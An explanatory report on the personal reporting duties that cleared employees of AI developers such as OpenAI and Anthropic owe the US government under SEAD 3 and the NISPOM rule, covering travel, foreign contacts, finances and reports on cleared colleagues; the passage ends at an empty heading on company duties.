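# What cleared employees of AI developers owe the United States government

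## Who is cleared at AI developers and what they agree to

A security clearance is a decision by the United States government that a person is eligible for access to classified information, up to a given level. Most people who hold one are soldiers, civil servants or employees of defense contractors. In the last few years, some employees of AI developers, the companies that build large AI models, now hold clearances too. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, do classified work for the government and hire people from the intelligence agencies.

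Besides their ordinary duties to their employer, cleared employees have personal obligations to the government. They must report certain foreign contacts and travel, accept continuing checks on their records, report some kinds of behavior in other people, and keep classified information secret for life. Nobody wrote these rules with AI in mind. The same wording applies to a welder on a submarine program and a machine-learning researcher in San Francisco, which causes much of the uncertainty about the researcher's position.

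### Levels, eligibility and access

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, classifies information by the harm a leak would do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Clearances use the same labels. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material with extra access controls and its own nondisclosure agreement. Special access programs add similar controls, mostly for military projects. Security staff write "TS/SCI" for the combination of Top Secret and SCI, and call classified material outside both SCI and special access programs "collateral". The Department of Energy, which keeps the nuclear weapons secrets, has a parallel system with clearances called Q and L.

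The order lets a person see classified information only if an agency has found the person eligible, the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person needs the information for a job. Eligibility is a finding about someone's trustworthiness, while access is permission to see particular secrets. An engineer who has Top Secret eligibility but no classified project therefore does not have access to any classified information.

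Job advertisements often call for "a clearance" without distinguishing eligibility from access, but those written by security professionals do distinguish them. OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, a posting for a manager of the company's compartmented programs, separately lists active Top Secret eligibility, current SCI access and a current counterintelligence polygraph. A candidate could easily have Top Secret eligibility without the other two.

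People cannot apply for a clearance themselves. They need a sponsor with a reason to request one. As a rule, only US citizens qualify, with narrow exceptions for limited access. This requirement rules out much of the staff at companies that recruit researchers worldwide.

### From sponsor to security officer

The sponsor first checks whether the company has a facility clearance, a finding that the company itself is eligible for access to classified information. Under the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the regulation that binds companies holding classified contracts, a government agency that awards a contract requiring such access requests a clearance for the company if it does not have one. A cleared contractor can do the same for a subcontractor. Either request must be based on a valid government requirement. Proposals to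 clear AI researchers who do no government work have trouble meeting that condition.

The company then declares its foreign ties so that the government can judge whether a foreign interest has the power to direct it. This matters for AI developers that have taken money from foreign investors. If a foreign interest has that power, the company stays ineligible until it has put protective measures in place. The rule also requires clearances for a few officials, including the senior management official and the people in charge of security and the insider threat program. Every AI developer with a facility clearance therefore has at least one cleared executive, even if that executive never reads a classified document.

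Most companies deal with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which decides whether contractor employees are eligible for access to classified information, inspects the companies and approves the computers that hold classified data. By the Department of Defense's count, DCSA oversaw about 12,500 cleared entities in 2020 and served 33 other agencies by agreement. However, the Director of National Intelligence keeps authority over SCI, and the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervise their own contractors.

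DCSA vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's suit against the Pentagon.

A company's facility security officer (FSO) receives security reports from cleared staff and passes them to the government. Anthropic's *Facility Security Officer (FSO)*, a job posting from early 2025 or earlier, describes someone who would direct "the government security program" at the company. A later posting, Anthropic's *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, describes something like a deputy, who would take in reports of foreign travel and foreign contacts and open and close clearance cases. An Anthropic employee who owes the government a report thus normally gives it to a colleague who is also paid by Anthropic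 and holds its stock. This arrangement is standard across the defense industry.

### Where the duties come from

Most of the law on security clearances comes from executive orders. Executive Order 12968, from 1995, sets the terms on which the government grants eligibility for access to classified information. It defines "employee" to include the staff of contractors and subcontractors, so a cleared engineer at OpenAI counts as an employee under the order, just as an analyst at the Pentagon does. Executive Order 13467, from 2008, made the Director of National Intelligence the Security Executive Agent, who writes common clearance policy for the executive branch.

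In that role, the Director issued Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3) in December 2016. The directive, in force since June 12, 2017, lists what cleared people must report. It applies to "covered individuals", meaning anyone, including contractors, who has access to classified information or holds a sensitive position. The exceptions are the President and Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices, presidentially appointed federal judges, and governors.

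A separate line of authority applies to companies. In 1990 some 21 agencies had their own industrial security requirements, which differed even on the type of safe a contractor had to use for the same document. Executive Order 12829 replaced these requirements in 1993 with a single National Industrial Security Program. The program's rules are in the NISPOM rule, 32 CFR Part 117, which took effect in February 2021. It connected the two lines of authority by adding SEAD 3 reporting to the obligations of cleared contractors and their staff.

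SEAD 3 defines its covered individuals by access, while the Department of Defense describes its rule as covering all contractor personnel with *eligibility*. Under the Department's wording, an AI researcher who has been cleared but is still waiting for a project already has to report. The rule covers only eligibility obtained through the industrial program. A lab employee who holds a clearance as an Army reservist, for example, is still a covered individual but reports to the Army, and the lab's FSO may not know about the clearance.

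Several documents put all this into effect, and it helps to see who signs which.

| Document | Who signs or issues it | When |
|---|---|---|
| SF 328, on foreign interests | The company | During processing for a facility clearance |
| DD 441, security agreement | The company and DCSA | During the same processing; either side can end it on 30 days' notice |
| DD 254, classification specification | The contracting agency | With each classified contract |
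| SF-86, questionnaire on the person's life and contacts | The employee | After sponsorship, before the investigation |
| SF 312, standard nondisclosure agreement | The employee | After the finding of eligibility, before first access |
| SCI nondisclosure agreement | The employee | Before first access to SCI |

The first three entries in the table concern the company. The nondisclosure agreements are between the individual and the United States, so the employer is not a party to them and cannot waive them. SEAD 3 is not in the table because nobody signs it. Its duties come with the clearance, and new holders usually learn about them at a security briefing. The contracts an employee signs therefore do not list all of the employee's duties.

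### How AI developers come to have cleared staff

Contracts are the main route. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used "Claude Gov", a set of models for national security customers. In Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that his company was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. (The Department of Defense has gone by "Department of War" since September 2025.)

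The Department of War's relationship with Anthropic broke down in February 2026 over two limits that the company placed on military use. The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two have been in court since. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on the day of the break, and its defense of the agreement relied heavily on the role of its staff. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises that cleared forward-deployed engineers, who work alongside the customer, will help the government, and that cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop". Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its makers intend, and few of them would have had reason to apply for a clearance before this agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) also listed cleared staff among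 the safeguards that OpenAI cited, along with the contract and the company's control over how it deploys its models.

How many cleared people a developer needs depends a good deal on how it delivers the model. OpenAI runs its models for the department from the cloud, with safety software that it operates and updates itself, and someone has to maintain that software on a classified network. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's part ended when it handed over the model. It could not see the department's prompts or alter the model afterward. A company that delivers a model this way can serve a classified customer with relatively few cleared staff.

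Even Anthropic has some jobs that require a clearance. Its *Solutions Architect, Applied AI (National Security)* job requires TS/SCI and involves frequent trips to customer sites. AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals* reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, said in a sworn declaration that to his knowledge Anthropic was the only AI company where cleared personnel had done the development work. This account is secondhand, and Ramasamy was an interested party responding to the government's complaint that Anthropic employs foreign nationals. If the claim is right, some of the company's cleared employees build models and know about the lab's most valuable work.

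Safety testing needs cleared people too. Anthropic's FSO posting ties the job to tests, run with government agencies, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For example, judging whether a model's answer about nuclear weapon design is dangerously correct requires someone who knows the correct answer, which is classified.

More AI companies made agreements for classified work in May 2026. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported agreements with seven companies on May 1. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight: SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, described the networks as secret and top-secret. Several of these firms sell chips or cloud computing and had cleared workforces long before there was demand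 for chatbots on classified networks, while Reflection is a startup. The release gives no staffing figures for any of them, so the agreements show which companies have reason to clear people but not how many they have cleared.

OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist*, advertised in 2026, would verify clearances, nominate employees for access, brief them in and out of programs, and guide them through "reportable events". The special programs manager would set up and run SCI facilities, the shielded rooms in which people may handle such material, and deal with intelligence agency customers. By the autumn, then, OpenAI was hiring for intelligence work of some kind. OpenAI had amended its February agreement in March to exclude the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), unless they sign a new one. The hiring doesn't necessarily contradict this, because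 some intelligence agencies, such as the CIA, are outside the Pentagon.

A smaller group consists of corporate security staff who need to hear what the government knows about threats to the company. There is less evidence about this group. *Head of Industrial Security*, a 2025 OpenAI job posting, asks for an active TS/SCI clearance and lists liaising with the government "to ensure timely awareness of potential threats" as a duty. Some of those warnings will be classified. The Department of Homeland Security has a program for sharing secrets with operators of critical infrastructure, which could in principle clear such people without an ordinary classified contract, but no public record shows an AI developer using it. OpenAI also requires a clearance for its senior global security investigator, who looks for insider threats among employees and suppliers, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026),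 an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

### Former officials

The last route is to hire people who got their clearances in government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, November 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* investigation. OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff, and its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

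Not all of these people are cleared, because access ends when the job that needed it ends. A retired CIA officer who joins an AI developer and does no classified work is no longer a covered individual under SEAD 3 and does not have to report foreign trips to the lab's FSO. The officer is still bound by the secrecy promised while in service, which lasts for life and often includes government review of what the officer writes. A colleague who has never worked for the government but supports a classified contract has both secrecy and reporting duties. A former officer who moves onto the lab's classified work owes the most, because they take on these current duties through the new employer while remaining bound by their earlier promises to the agency.

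A dormant clearance falls between these cases. For about two years after someone leaves, a new sponsor can usually revive their eligibility without a full new investigation. An Anthropic advertisement for a national security policy role therefore accepts candidates who have an active TS/SCI clearance "or held one in the last two years". Someone hired for the role may have no access on the first day of work and regain it some months later, and the reporting duties would return with the clearance.

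The current clearance status of the best-known people, Nakasone and Cohen, is not public. Agencies sometimes keep retired senior officials cleared as consultants or advisers, and neither company has said whether either of them has access to classified information today.

### How many there are

No AI developer publishes how many cleared employees it has, and the figures in circulation count insider-risk jobs instead. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm that Huxiu cites, counted 33 insider-risk hiring positions at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from 9. These counts don't measure cleared staff, because many insider-risk jobs need no clearance and most cleared jobs involve other work.

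The best clues to how many employees are cleared come from how the companies staff their industrial security teams. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic told applicants that they would be the second hire on its team since the program began. Two people can look after dozens of cleared colleagues, perhaps a few hundred, but hardly thousands. OpenAI's *Industrial Security Lead* (2026), posted that February, offered up to $275,000 a year plus equity. OpenAI was recruiting at several levels and warned applicants of a "high-volume operational queue". This suggests a larger or faster-growing cleared population than Anthropic's, though a queue can also be long because government processing is slow.

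## What cleared employees must report about themselves

Every cleared employee of an AI developer owes the government the same basic reports. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) lists them in *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3), discussed in the previous section. Covered individuals must report a listed activity before they take part in it, or otherwise as soon as possible after it starts. They can report a wedding or a holiday in advance, but they must report an arrest as soon as possible afterward.

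SEAD 3 reports go to the head of the agency that sponsors the clearance, or to a designee. In practice, a contractor's employee tells the FSO, who enters the report in the Defense Information System for Security (DISS), the Pentagon's clearance database. FSOs must also report on themselves. Under DCSA's *The NISPOM Rule*, a page of guidance for contractors, a second account holder at the company files those reports.

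The reporting duties begin while the government is still deciding whether someone is eligible, according to DCSA, and they depend on the person's level of eligibility rather than the classification of the work. A researcher with Top Secret eligibility must report everything on the longer Top Secret list, even if their only project is Secret.

### Travel

SEAD 3 requires cleared employees to submit an itinerary for every unofficial trip abroad and, with some exceptions, to get approval before they leave. An agency can refuse if the trip presents an unacceptable risk and the agency can't reasonably ensure the safety of the traveler or of classified information. Someone who goes anyway may lose their eligibility. The agency can also require a counterintelligence briefing before the trip. Travel to Puerto Rico, Guam and other US territories doesn't count as foreign travel.

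SEAD 3 gives travelers five business days after they return to report any departure from their itinerary. The same deadline applies to unplanned day trips to Canada or Mexico. In an emergency, the traveler must at least tell a supervisor before leaving and file the full report within five business days of returning. ODNI's *Frequently Asked Questions for Employees* (May 2017) says that someone taking a driving holiday in Europe with no hotels booked should keep a record of the route and submit the changes afterward.

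SEAD 3 has no separate rule for airport layovers. In ClearanceJobs' *Border Hops and Layover Jaunts* (2026), Sean Bigley, a former clearance lawyer, writes that a traveler who plans to leave the international transit zone generally needs approval, even for a few hours. His example is someone who would not get approval to visit China and books a flight to Australia with a 12-hour layover in Beijing. He writes that calling the day in the city "unplanned" would convince nobody and would raise doubts about the person's integrity.

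The reasons for collecting itineraries apply fairly directly to AI researchers. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing for cleared people, lists emerging technologies, pioneering research and proprietary secrets among the things foreign adversaries want from them. In one of its examples of targeting, a traveler meets someone with shared interests at a professional conference. An agency that knows about a trip beforehand can warn the traveler about such approaches.

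### Contact with foreign nationals

Cleared employees must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity. That term covers foreign spy services and private organizations and individuals who collect information against the United States. *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3* points out that this rule has no exemption for casual contact, so even a single conversation must be reported.

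SEAD 3 requires cleared employees to report any continuing association with other foreign nationals that involves "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact". This applies whether they meet in person or only write to each other online. After the first report, the employee must update it only if the nature of the contact changes significantly. Employees don't have to report limited or casual public contact unless another rule requires it.

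SEAD 3 also covers "any contact with a foreign national that involves the exchange of personal information". ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) describes this as the first such requirement for clearance holders. The directive doesn't define personal information, and the clause is hard to reconcile with the exemption for casual contact. For example, if an employee tells a foreign stranger on a train about a divorce, the conversation is both casual and personal. ODNI left specific guidance to agencies.

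### What Secret and Top Secret holders must report

Apart from travel and contacts, what employees must report depends on their level of eligibility. The table below lists the reportable activities in SEAD 3 and the data that its appendix requires in each report, if the employee has them. In the table, "Secret" includes Confidential and the Department of Energy's L clearance, and "Top Secret" includes the department's Q clearance.

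| Activity | Secret | Top Secret | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unofficial foreign travel | Yes | Yes | Itinerary, dates, carriers, passport data; foreign companions' names and relationship to the traveler; contacts with foreign governments, companies or citizens, and the reason; an emergency contact's name, address, phone number and relationship; suspicious events and legal or customs trouble |
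| Contact with foreign intelligence | Yes | Yes | Service, names, dates, nature of the contact, chance of further contact |
| Continuing tie to a foreign national | Yes | Yes | Name, citizenship, occupation, nature of the relationship, duration and frequency of contact, current status |
| Foreign citizenship | Yes | Yes | Country, basis, date of application or receipt |
| Foreign passport or identity card for travel | Yes | Yes | Country, number, dates, reasons for having and using it |
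| Attempts to get protected information by elicitation, blackmail or other means | Yes | Yes | Dates, names, method, electronic address, information sought, background |
| Media contact seeking classified or other legally protected information | Yes | Yes | Date, outlet, journalist's name, purpose, whether such information was involved |
| Arrest | Yes | Yes | Date, place, charges, outcome |
| Bankruptcy, or a debt over 120 days late | Yes | Yes | Type of problem, dollar value, reason |
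| Alcohol or drug treatment | Yes | Yes | Reason, provider's contact details, dates |
| Garnished wages, or an unusual gain of $10,000 or more | No | Yes | Type, dollar value, reason |
| Direct involvement in foreign business | No | Yes | Nature of involvement, countries, name of business |
| Foreign bank account | No | Yes | Institution and country |
| Foreign property | No | Yes | Location, value, balance due, purpose, how the owner acquired it |
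| Voting in a foreign election | No | Yes | Date, country, election |
| Adoption of a child who is not a US citizen | No | Yes | Country, foreign agency, travel, intermediary, adoptive parents' ties to the country |
| Cohabitant | No | Yes | Name, citizenship, date and place of birth, duration |
| Marriage | No | Yes | Spouse's name, citizenship, date and place of birth; date of marriage |
| Foreign roommate for more than 30 days | No | Yes | Same data as for a continuing tie |

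Under SEAD 3, a cohabitant is someone who lives with the employee and shares bonds of affection, obligation or other commitment, while someone who shares the rent for convenience is a roommate. Employees with Top Secret clearances must report spouses and cohabitants of any nationality, but roommates only if they are foreign.

Much of this information is about other people. An employee who marries has to give the government the spouse's date and place of birth, and one who travels has to give an emergency contact's home address. These people may have no connection with classified work, and SEAD 3 doesn't require the employee to ask for their consent.

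### How the rules change for contractors

Contractors under the Pentagon's supervision also follow DCSA's Industrial Security Letter 2021-02, issued on August 12, 2021. The letter makes some of SEAD 3's requirements easier to meet, especially the requirement for prior approval of travel. *SEAD-3 Reporting Requirements & Standard Practice Procedures* (Exum and McEllen, 2024), an industry presentation, restates the letter's main provisions.

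Under the letter, the employee tells the FSO about the trip and provides a complete itinerary. The FSO then reports the trip and gives the employee a government tip sheet on safe travel. If the destination appears in a particular US intelligence threat assessment, the FSO also arranges a briefing with a DCSA counterintelligence agent. After these steps, the Department of Defense considers the trip approved.

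Most contractor staff now only have to give notice before foreign travel, instead of getting the prior approval described in SEAD 3. A researcher with an ordinary Top Secret clearance at an AI developer can therefore usually fly to a conference abroad without waiting for the government to respond, although the directive still lets agencies refuse a trip.

The paperwork burden explains part of this. In its *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM); Amendment* (2021), the Department of Defense acknowledged contractors' complaints about having to submit travel reports individually. More than a million employees are involved, according to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*. The department postponed the travel requirement, which took effect on August 24, 2022. By then, DCSA had built a tool that lets an FSO upload many people's trips together.

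Companies that use the tool must upload at least every 30 days. The employee still has to tell the FSO before leaving, but the government may not hear about a week in Tokyo until the traveler is home, when it is too late to refuse the trip. Exum and McEllen give a limit of 120 days for combined reports on people who travel routinely, but the limit in DCSA's travel guidance is 30 days. The longer period seems to come from the 2021 letter, while the shorter one applies to the later upload tool. An FSO who uploads every 30 days will satisfy both.

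The list of countries that require a briefing is old. It comes from the March 2018 threat assessment, according to DCSA's *Industry Tools*. The list includes Mexico, but DCSA's *SEAD 3 Job Aid* (2022) exempts contractors traveling there from the briefing.

Stricter rules may apply to employees with SCI or special program access. DCSA tells contractors to ask their government customers about additional travel requirements for these employees. Some intelligence agencies also have their own forms for foreign contacts, which according to ClearanceJobs required people to report even passive social media connections. At AI developers that are now hiring for SCI work, cleared employees may therefore not all have the same duties. Companies can also add their own rules. FISWG's *Standard Practice and Procedures*, a sample policy from an industry working group, requires five business days' notice before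 a trip, a period that SEAD 3 doesn't specify.

The 2021 letter also narrows what counts as an exchange of personal information. According to Exum and McEllen, the employee must know the foreign national's name and nationality, and must either expect further contact or have already had repeated contact. The information must also be something the public couldn't reasonably be expected to find and the employee wouldn't willingly make public. The conversation on the train normally wouldn't count, because the two strangers don't expect to meet again.

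In other areas the letter is more detailed than SEAD 3. Covered individuals at every level must report cryptocurrency they know is backed by a foreign state and wallets they know are hosted by a foreign exchange. They must also report certain mental health matters, including hospitalization, diagnoses such as bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, and any condition they feel substantially impairs their judgment.

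DCSA lists the 2021 letter as in effect, and no replacement has appeared. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter 2026-01* (2026), issued on May 20, deals with insider threat programs and does not change the travel rules. In a recent article for ClearanceJobs, the clearance lawyer John Berry describes the same procedure of telling the FSO first. The 2026 letter includes a notice that its contents lack the force of law and only clarify existing requirements. If the same is true of the 2021 letter, an employee who follows it is relying on DCSA's reading of a directive whose wording is stricter.

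### Colleagues and co-authors

AI developers recruit worldwide, so their cleared researchers may work with foreign nationals every day. Under SEAD 3, whether a colleague is a foreign national depends on citizenship, regardless of birthplace. A colleague born in Shanghai who has become a US citizen is not a foreign contact, even if they have kept a second nationality. A colleague with a green card is still a foreign national. The share of AI researchers born abroad would therefore overstate the share who could be the subject of a contact report.

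Cleared employees do not normally have to report ordinary work with foreign colleagues. Under DCSA's guidance, they must report a relationship with a foreign colleague if it continues and involves affection, intimacy or an obligation beyond the workplace. They must also report it if it extends outside work and the two exchange personal information, especially information that could help a foreign intelligence service target the employee. DCSA does not count details that people exchange to be "personable, not personal", or information about themselves that employees share on their employer's behalf for a work matter.

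A cleared employee need not report a weekly meeting with a Canadian engineer, but must report a romance with one. Close friendships are harder to judge. Suppose a cleared researcher and a foreign colleague have shared a desk for three years, eat lunch together and know about each other's family troubles. Their friendship could amount to a bond of affection even if they never see each other outside the office. DCSA expects such bonds to be "relatively apparent" and leaves the question of personal information to the employee's "critical thinking".

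ODNI's advice has a similar gap. One question in its FAQ is about joining a friend and his foreign business partners for lunch "on occasion". ODNI answers that a single lunch is not continuing contact and would not normally need to be reported, but it does not address occasional lunches.

An older version of DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid* listed official and unofficial foreign contacts separately and marked both as reportable. DCSA later merged them into one category and added links to guidance on particular situations. A lab that still trains people with the older table could end up collecting reports about half of its research staff.

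The reporting rule is a little less clear for co-authors outside the company than for colleagues. If a researcher writes a paper for the lab with someone at a foreign university, their emails are work, and DCSA's exclusion seems to apply. It doesn't apply to a paper written at weekends without the employer's involvement. That collaboration isn't reportable merely because it continues, but personal obligations can develop between people who depend on each other for a publication. The guidance doesn't address this case, so the employee would have to ask the FSO.

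### Conferences abroad

DCSA's guidance draws the line between work and private life differently for travel. A trip is official only if it directly supports an established US government contract whose ultimate customer is the United States. A researcher's trip to Vienna to present a paper is therefore unofficial foreign travel, even if the AI developer pays for it and regards it as part of the job. So is a week at the developer's London office, or a trip to help a foreign government use the developer's models.

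The researcher's contacts at the conference may still count as work contacts, and most need no contact report. According to ODNI, nobody has to ask people's citizenship at a conference unless the contact becomes close and continuing. But the employee should report to the security office anyone who seems to be trying to obtain sensitive or classified information.

Cleared employees must still include some of these people in their travel reports. SEAD 3's appendix requires travelers to report planned contacts with foreign citizens and companies, with the reason for each, and to report unplanned contacts after the trip. Read literally, the second requirement could cover everyone a researcher talks to at a poster session. But the appendix requires only data that are "available and applicable", and Berry's ClearanceJobs list of what security offices may want to know mentions only "planned or significant"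 contacts. Limiting reports to those contacts seems to be the only workable reading for a conference with thousands of foreign participants.

Some organizations collect more than DCSA requires. A foreign-contact form from the National Academies (2022) lists conferences among the ways of meeting someone and includes a question about whether the two people exchanged business cards, phone numbers or addresses. A business card would rarely count as personal information under DCSA's test, since people hand it out willingly. An employee whose company uses a form like this must also follow the company's rule.

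### Share sales

AI developers pay staff partly in shares, which employees can sell for large sums when the company lists on an exchange or arranges a tender offer, in which investors buy stock from staff. SEAD 3 requires Top Secret holders to report a gain above $10,000 only if it is unusual, and its examples are inheritances and winnings.

DCSA describes an unusual gain as a windfall. Performance bonuses don't count, and neither do properly documented proceeds from selling personal assets at a reasonable valuation, because the employee is turning something they already own into money. Selling shares in an organized tender offer or on a public exchange should easily qualify as such a sale, even if it brings in several million dollars.

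It is less clear whether employees must report a private sale. If a foreign investor offers an employee twice the price of the last tender offer, the sale may no longer be at a reasonable valuation, and the offer raises questions about the buyer's motive. DCSA gives no method for valuing shares in a private company. Employees may also have to report what they do with the money. Top Secret holders must report foreign bank accounts, foreign property and direct involvement in a foreign business, so they must report an apartment in Lisbon even if they did not have to report the share sale that paid for it.

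### One employee's reports

A hypothetical researcher has Top Secret eligibility but no SCI access. She is in a serious relationship with a French citizen, and they decide to live together. In July they travel to Vancouver, where she presents her lab's paper at a conference and has arranged to meet a Canadian co-author. On the last day she makes an unplanned visit to a startup in Victoria, and she flies home on a Sunday. In September she sells $400,000 of shares in a tender offer and puts some of the money in a new joint account in France.

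| Event | Deadline | Recipient | What the report reveals about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relationship becomes a continuing bond of affection | As soon as possible | FSO, then DISS | The partner's name, citizenship and occupation; how long and how often they have been in contact |
| They move in together | Before the move | FSO, then DISS | The partner's date and place of birth |
| Conference trip | Before departure | FSO; then DISS before the trip, or in a bulk upload at most 30 days after the last | The partner as a traveling companion; the co-author and the reason for meeting; the emergency contact's address and phone number |
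| Visit to Victoria | The Friday after her return | FSO, then DISS | The startup, and significant contacts with its foreign staff |
| Tender offer | No report | Nobody | Nothing |
| French bank account | Before she opens it | FSO, then DISS | The bank and country; SEAD 3 does not require the joint owner's name |

The exception for Canada covers only unplanned day trips, so it doesn't apply to her. Being sent by the lab doesn't exempt her either, because the paper is unrelated to a US government contract. If a stranger in Vancouver had pressed her about her classified work, she would have had to report the attempt as soon as possible. If she had suspected that a foreign intelligence service was involved, the FSO should also have told a DCSA counterintelligence agent directly.

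If she held Secret eligibility, she would not have to report the move or the bank account. The government would still know about the partner from her reports of the relationship and the trip. In either case, the lab learns these facts before the government does.

If she forgets the travel report, Berry's advice in ClearanceJobs is to tell the FSO as soon as she notices. A prompt correction often resolves an honest mistake, while keeping quiet can raise doubts about her candor. She also shouldn't assume the government already knows about the trip from automated checks, because they don't replace her duty to report it.

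### Elon Musk and SpaceX

The most prominent allegation of missed reports concerns Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX. In December 2024, The New York Times' *Elon Musk and SpaceX face federal reviews* reported that he and the company had repeatedly failed to follow federal reporting rules meant to protect state secrets, including by not providing some details of his meetings with foreign leaders. Its sources were unnamed people with knowledge of the company. Under SEAD 3, reports of unofficial foreign travel must include contacts with foreign governments and the reasons for them, which would cover a meeting with a foreign leader.

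According to GMA News' *Elon Musk, SpaceX face federal reviews over security*, which summarizes the report, the Air Force, the Pentagon's inspector general and the undersecretary who oversees defense intelligence each had a review under way. Hammer (2024) recounts in *Musk faces scrutiny over security protocols and influence on Trump* that the Air Force had also recently denied Musk high-level access. In letters of May 1, 2025 about the SF-86 questionnaire, House Oversight Democrats (2025) cited press reports about Musk's conversations with Vladimir Putin and about Chinese investment in SpaceX.

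The Times had filed a Freedom of Information Act request with DCSA for a list of Musk's clearances, and it sued to get them. Musk weakened the government's argument about his privacy by discussing his clearances himself. In *Judge forces Trump administration to tell what security clearance Musk had*, Marcus quotes him as writing in February 2025 that he had held a top secret clearance "for many years" and had other clearances that were themselves classified. Judge Denise Cote ruled for the newspaper on October 8, 2025, finding that the public has an interest in knowing whether the head of SpaceX holds the appropriate clearances.

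The newspaper requested a two-page document, not Musk's questionnaire or any investigative files (Department of Justice, *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Def. Counterintelligence & Sec. Agency*, 2025). Government Executive (2025) reported that the judge also thought the list, with any conditions or waivers, could show how well DCSA carries out continuous vetting. In March 2026 the court let the government redact two categories of clearances (Department of Justice, *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence & Security Agency*, 2026).

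The lawsuit was about which clearances Musk has, so it didn't settle whether he or SpaceX broke the reporting rules. The outcomes of the three reviews remain unclear. The claim of repeated failures still rests mainly on the newspaper's unnamed sources, although the existence of several reviews suggests officials took it seriously.

When the Times published its report, Musk was also running xAI, an AI developer he had founded in 2023 and that was then a separate company. SpaceX now owns xAI and is among the firms with agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the allegations concern the head of a company that does classified AI work. Executives at other AI developers have these duties too. Under DCSA's guidance, a company's senior management official must be cleared to the same level as the company. At a company with a Top Secret facility clearance, such as Anthropic,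 that executive must therefore report everything on the Top Secret list. The same executive appoints the FSO who receives the reports.

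## What they must report about other people

Besides their own travel and contacts, cleared employees must report certain conduct by other people, but only if those people are also cleared. This duty comes from SEAD 3. Their employer has a separate duty under the NISPOM rule to report on its staff, and one part of that duty applies to anyone at any of the company's sites. The two duties are easy to confuse because both kinds of report usually go through the FSO.

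### The employee's duty

Section F.3 of SEAD 3 requires covered individuals to alert their agency to eight kinds of conduct by other covered individuals. The table shortens ODNI's categories, and the examples are unofficial.

| Category in SEAD 3 | What it might mean at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Unwillingness to follow rules or cooperate with security requirements | A colleague keeps taking a phone into the SCI facility after warnings |
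| Unexplained affluence or excessive debt | A colleague spends far more than salary and share sales could explain |
| Alcohol abuse | A colleague is repeatedly drunk at work, as opposed to drinking at an office party |
| Illegal use or misuse of drugs | A colleague uses cannabis, even where state law allows it |
| Apparent or suspected mental health issues, if there is reason to believe they may affect the person's ability to protect secrets | A colleague has delusions about the people on a classified project; seeing a therapist would not be enough |
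| Criminal conduct | A colleague trades shares on inside knowledge of an unreleased model |
| Any activity that raises doubts about the person's continued eligibility | A colleague talks of leaking a classified document |
| Misuse of government property or information systems | A colleague runs a personal project on a classified network; the lab's own computers are not government property |

The category about doubts is broad enough to make the other seven almost unnecessary. It is also the oldest, dating from Executive Order 12968. Cleared employees were "encouraged and expected" to report such information under that order, according to *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003), a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research center, PERSEREC. By 1998, people with SCI access already had a firmer obligation.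 Under SEAD 3, all cleared employees "shall" report it.

Cleared employees don't have to report someone for disagreeing with how governments use AI. Many people at AI developers argue about this in public, and a cleared researcher who signs an open letter against autonomous weapons has done nothing reportable. But if a researcher tells a cleared friend that he would leak secrets to stop such a weapon, the friend must report it. Lawful whistleblowing is different from leaking and has its own protections.

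Most employees of an AI developer have no clearance, so F.3 doesn't cover most of what a cleared employee sees at work. A cleared employee doesn't have to report an uncleared colleague who drinks too much, for example. The duty nearly always excludes foreign colleagues too, since foreign nationals can't normally hold clearances. The employee must still report a foreign colleague who tries to draw out classified information, but under the previous section's rules on approaches made to the employee. In practice, an employee may not know which colleagues are cleared.

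Agencies can lengthen the list. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* adds, among other things, criminal charges that a court has dismissed and close relatives who live in a country whose interests may be adverse to those of the United States. It also requires reports within five days, while SEAD 3 sets no deadline in days for reports about others. The commission's list applies only to holders of its clearances, so it doesn't bind a researcher cleared through DCSA. A similar list at an AI developer could require cleared staff to report any cleared colleague whose parents live in China.

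### The company's duties

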